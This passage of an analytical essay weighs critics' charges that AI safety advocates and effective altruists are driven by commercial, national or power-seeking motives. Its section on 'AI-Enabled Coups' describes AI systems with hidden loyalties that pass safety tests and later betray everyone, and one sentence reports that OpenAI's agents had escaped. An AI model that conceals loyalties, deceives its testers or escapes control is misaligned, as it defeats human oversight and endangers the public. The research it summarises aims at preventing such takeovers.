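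In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that these ideas shape many conversations in Silicon Valley and that the label can help outsiders follow them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the ideas as if they believed them all. Someone may fear AI, for example, without wanting to live for a thousand years. To show that a particular person's advocacy serves transhumanism, a critic needs evidence about that person.

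### Commercial advantage

In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. A large company might do this by supporting rules that cost every company the same amount, which it can afford but a smaller competitor may not survive.

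A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for a startup that earns $20 million. Dario Amodei answered Sacks by citing a California safety law, supported by Anthropic, that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Under that exemption, the startup would pay nothing and the smallest company covered would pay 2% of its revenue. Anthropic's main rivals could all afford the cost, so such a law would do little to protect Anthropic from them.

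Anthropic's lobbying partly fits the charge. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the company greatly increased its spending on federal lobbying in the first half of the year and committed tens of millions of dollars to initiatives on regulating AI risk. Critics see a "troubling circularity" when companies lobby over their own rules. But some safety advocates accuse Anthropic of weakening regulation, for example by opposing enforcement before any harm occurs. *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (RealClearMarkets, 2026), written by the head of a college of public affairs, asks whether the company's altruism and its interests line up "too neatly". They may, but a company can also favour a good law out of self-interest.

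Another version of the charge is that safety warnings serve as publicity. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as so good that they are dangerous. The company made its conditional case for a pause in June, days after filing to go public.

A slowdown could directly help a leading company by holding its competitors behind it. This argument seems stronger than the one about publicity, since frightened customers and voters might demand restrictions on the product. The benefit still depends on how the slowdown works. If everyone stops, the leader keeps its position but gives up the sales from its next models, while slower competitors get time to copy what it already has.

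The accusation predates Anthropic's success. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the claim that Elon Musk and others raised fears about AI to win a technical race or increase sales. The survey responds that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made this claim. His donation suggests that he was worried early on, but he could still have found later that voicing the worry helped his business.

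Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction is harder to explain as marketing, because he gave up money to make it. He issued it when he resigned from Anthropic in September, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Constantin. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from inflating the company's value. Samuel Marks, who still works there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, a statement that could be either marketing or honest testimony.

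### National dominance, and the attack from Washington

Other critics see the language of safety as cover for keeping the United States ahead of China. The AI newsletter Forward Future compares Anthropic's outlook to that of Thiel and Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and calls the company "behaviorally no different from any hard-right big-stick war hawk". The writer says American military dominance may not be a bad thing, and disputes only the claim that Anthropic is fighting for the little guy.

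The charge that safety advocacy is a cover for American dominance has a factual basis, since Amodei has proposed that democracies gain a lead in AI and use it. But he says this publicly, so "cover" is the wrong word. It is harder to tell whether he wants the lead to make AI safer or invokes safety to justify the lead, because his policies would look much the same either way. The charge fails against MIRI, since an organization seeking American dominance would be unlikely to propose a treaty that stops American companies and gives China a founding seat on its council.

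In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, extends the complaint to longtermism and effective altruism as a whole. It says that both receive outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions and the politics allied to them, "especially from the current US administration".

A year later, that administration was attacking effective altruism by name. Forlini reports that in mid-September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called effective altruism's ideology dangerous and "pretty dystopian".

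Forlini attributes the hostility to the administration's wish to keep AI unregulated, because it feared losing ground to China, and to its worry that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies had raised. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown after Altman and Amodei warned of the danger. Opponents of regulation could also use attacks on a little-known movement to discredit a much more common fear. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

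Effective altruists are easy to attack for their demographics and politics. A 2024 survey of the movement found that 70% leaned left, about 69% were male, and 75% were white. But these figures don't show whether their arguments are sound. If 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk from AI, most of the people who see that risk can't be effective altruists. Forlini suggests that fear of AI grew after the attacks began. A single poll can't show whether the attacks caused this, especially a poll taken so soon after OpenAI's agents had escaped and Coxon's warning had reached more than 100 million people.

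#### A defence from inside the movement

In October Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who joined effective altruism in its earlier days, complained that critics judge the movement by its loudest members. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists the movement's other work. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the movement's money has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Members have also paid for campaigns to ban the pesticides most often used in suicides, to remove lead from paint, and to build more housing.

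Olvera says that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, because many people now join it out of concern about AI and have no interest in effective altruism. Most of the people Olvera knows in it work on narrow problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. The wing that puts the chance of extinction above 50% doesn't represent them. MacAskill himself found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disappointing.

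This is a fairly good answer to the claim that the movement is united behind a secret aim, though Olvera relies partly on personal acquaintance. It is a weaker answer to critics who worry about influence, since a minority can be powerful. Olvera also admits to suspecting, after many conversations, that more of the pessimistic wing believe in a real but smaller chance of extinction and express certainty to get people to act. If so, they are exaggerating a danger they believe in, which would be a reason to discount their estimates but would not show that they want power for themselves.

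### The opposite charge

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026), Connor Williams argued that effective altruists had become so entangled with the AI industry, and so willing to let AI inherit the future, that humanists should lead the opposition instead.

One member of the movement has described how effective altruists and AI companies became so close. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, so some of them joined AI companies. The companies became enormously valuable, which made those employees rich. They now give money to effective altruist organisations, some of which evaluate or oversee the same companies. Even if nobody intends it, an evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares may find it harder to conclude that Anthropic should close.

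An early investor in Anthropic has defended investing in AI and spending the profits on AI safety. He argued that the company would have found other investors anyway. But he conceded that critics could fairly object that this gives safety groups a reason to hope AI companies do well, since the groups then get more money.

Some people who received the movement's money still speak out. MIRI took millions from Open Philanthropy and still campaigns for a "sufficiently aggressive policy response", including a halt. Wiblin also wants governments to stop the race. Williams's charge is too broad if it covers everyone in effective altruism, but it raises a reasonable doubt about organisations whose funding depends on shares in the companies they judge. They could address that doubt by publishing what their donors own.

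### Safety researchers who study seizures of power

Some of the most careful work on how a small group could take over comes from AI safety researchers themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. The three wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI.

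They identify three new dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, and so no longer need human supporters. A company's chief could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which would pass safety tests and later betray everyone. A few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power step by step.

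A laboratory preparing a forcible pivotal act would need something much like the third of these. It would keep its strongest system from its rivals, use it to plan an operation they could not resist, and probably tell very few people. Davidson and colleagues recommend instead that several independent parties have access to the most advanced systems and that outsiders audit those systems for secret loyalties. Hadshar, in an interview introduced by Qureshi, worries that checks and balances that developed over centuries to work at human speed may not survive large AI workforces.

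No evidence could count against the charge if critics also dismissed this research as a cover, because they would then be treating both a paper that recommends a takeover and a paper on how to prevent takeovers as proof.

The same researchers' concerns can lead to opposite policies. In a LessWrong discussion of concentrated power, one reader argued that a pivotal act by the first group with superintelligence would stop dangerous weapons from spreading, and that some concentration of power was therefore necessary. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought regulation could make AI more or less centralised, depending on the rules' details. A licence that only three companies can obtain concentrates power, for example, while requiring every developer to admit outside inspectors spreads some of it.

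### Charges that contradict one another

The critics can't all be right about the same people.

| One charge | Another charge | Whether both could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists are holding America back (Trump officials) | Safety is cover for American dominance (Forward Future) | Only of different people, such as MIRI and Anthropic |
| Effective altruism fits the administration's politics (AlgorithmWatch) | It is an enemy of Americanism (the Department of War) | Only if something changed between 2025 and 2026, or the administration misjudged its friends |
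| Effective altruists organised a campaign to slow the industry (Wang) | They are too tied to the industry to stop it (Williams) | Yes, if they want a slowdown too mild to hurt the companies |
| Companies talk about doom to sell products | Builders would risk extinction for their ideals (Hendrycks) | Not of anyone whose talk of doom is insincere |

These contradictions show that people can infer opposite motives from the same donations and friendships, which is a good reason to distrust such inferences. Still, one charge in each pair may be true.

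Other charges are easy to reconcile. Torres and Williams could both be right that the movement is gaining power and that its power comes from the AI companies. Ngo's claim is compatible with nearly everything in the table because he describes the effects of people's actions. Advocates who disagree about Anthropic, China and the far future could still together gain more power than outsiders would trust them with.
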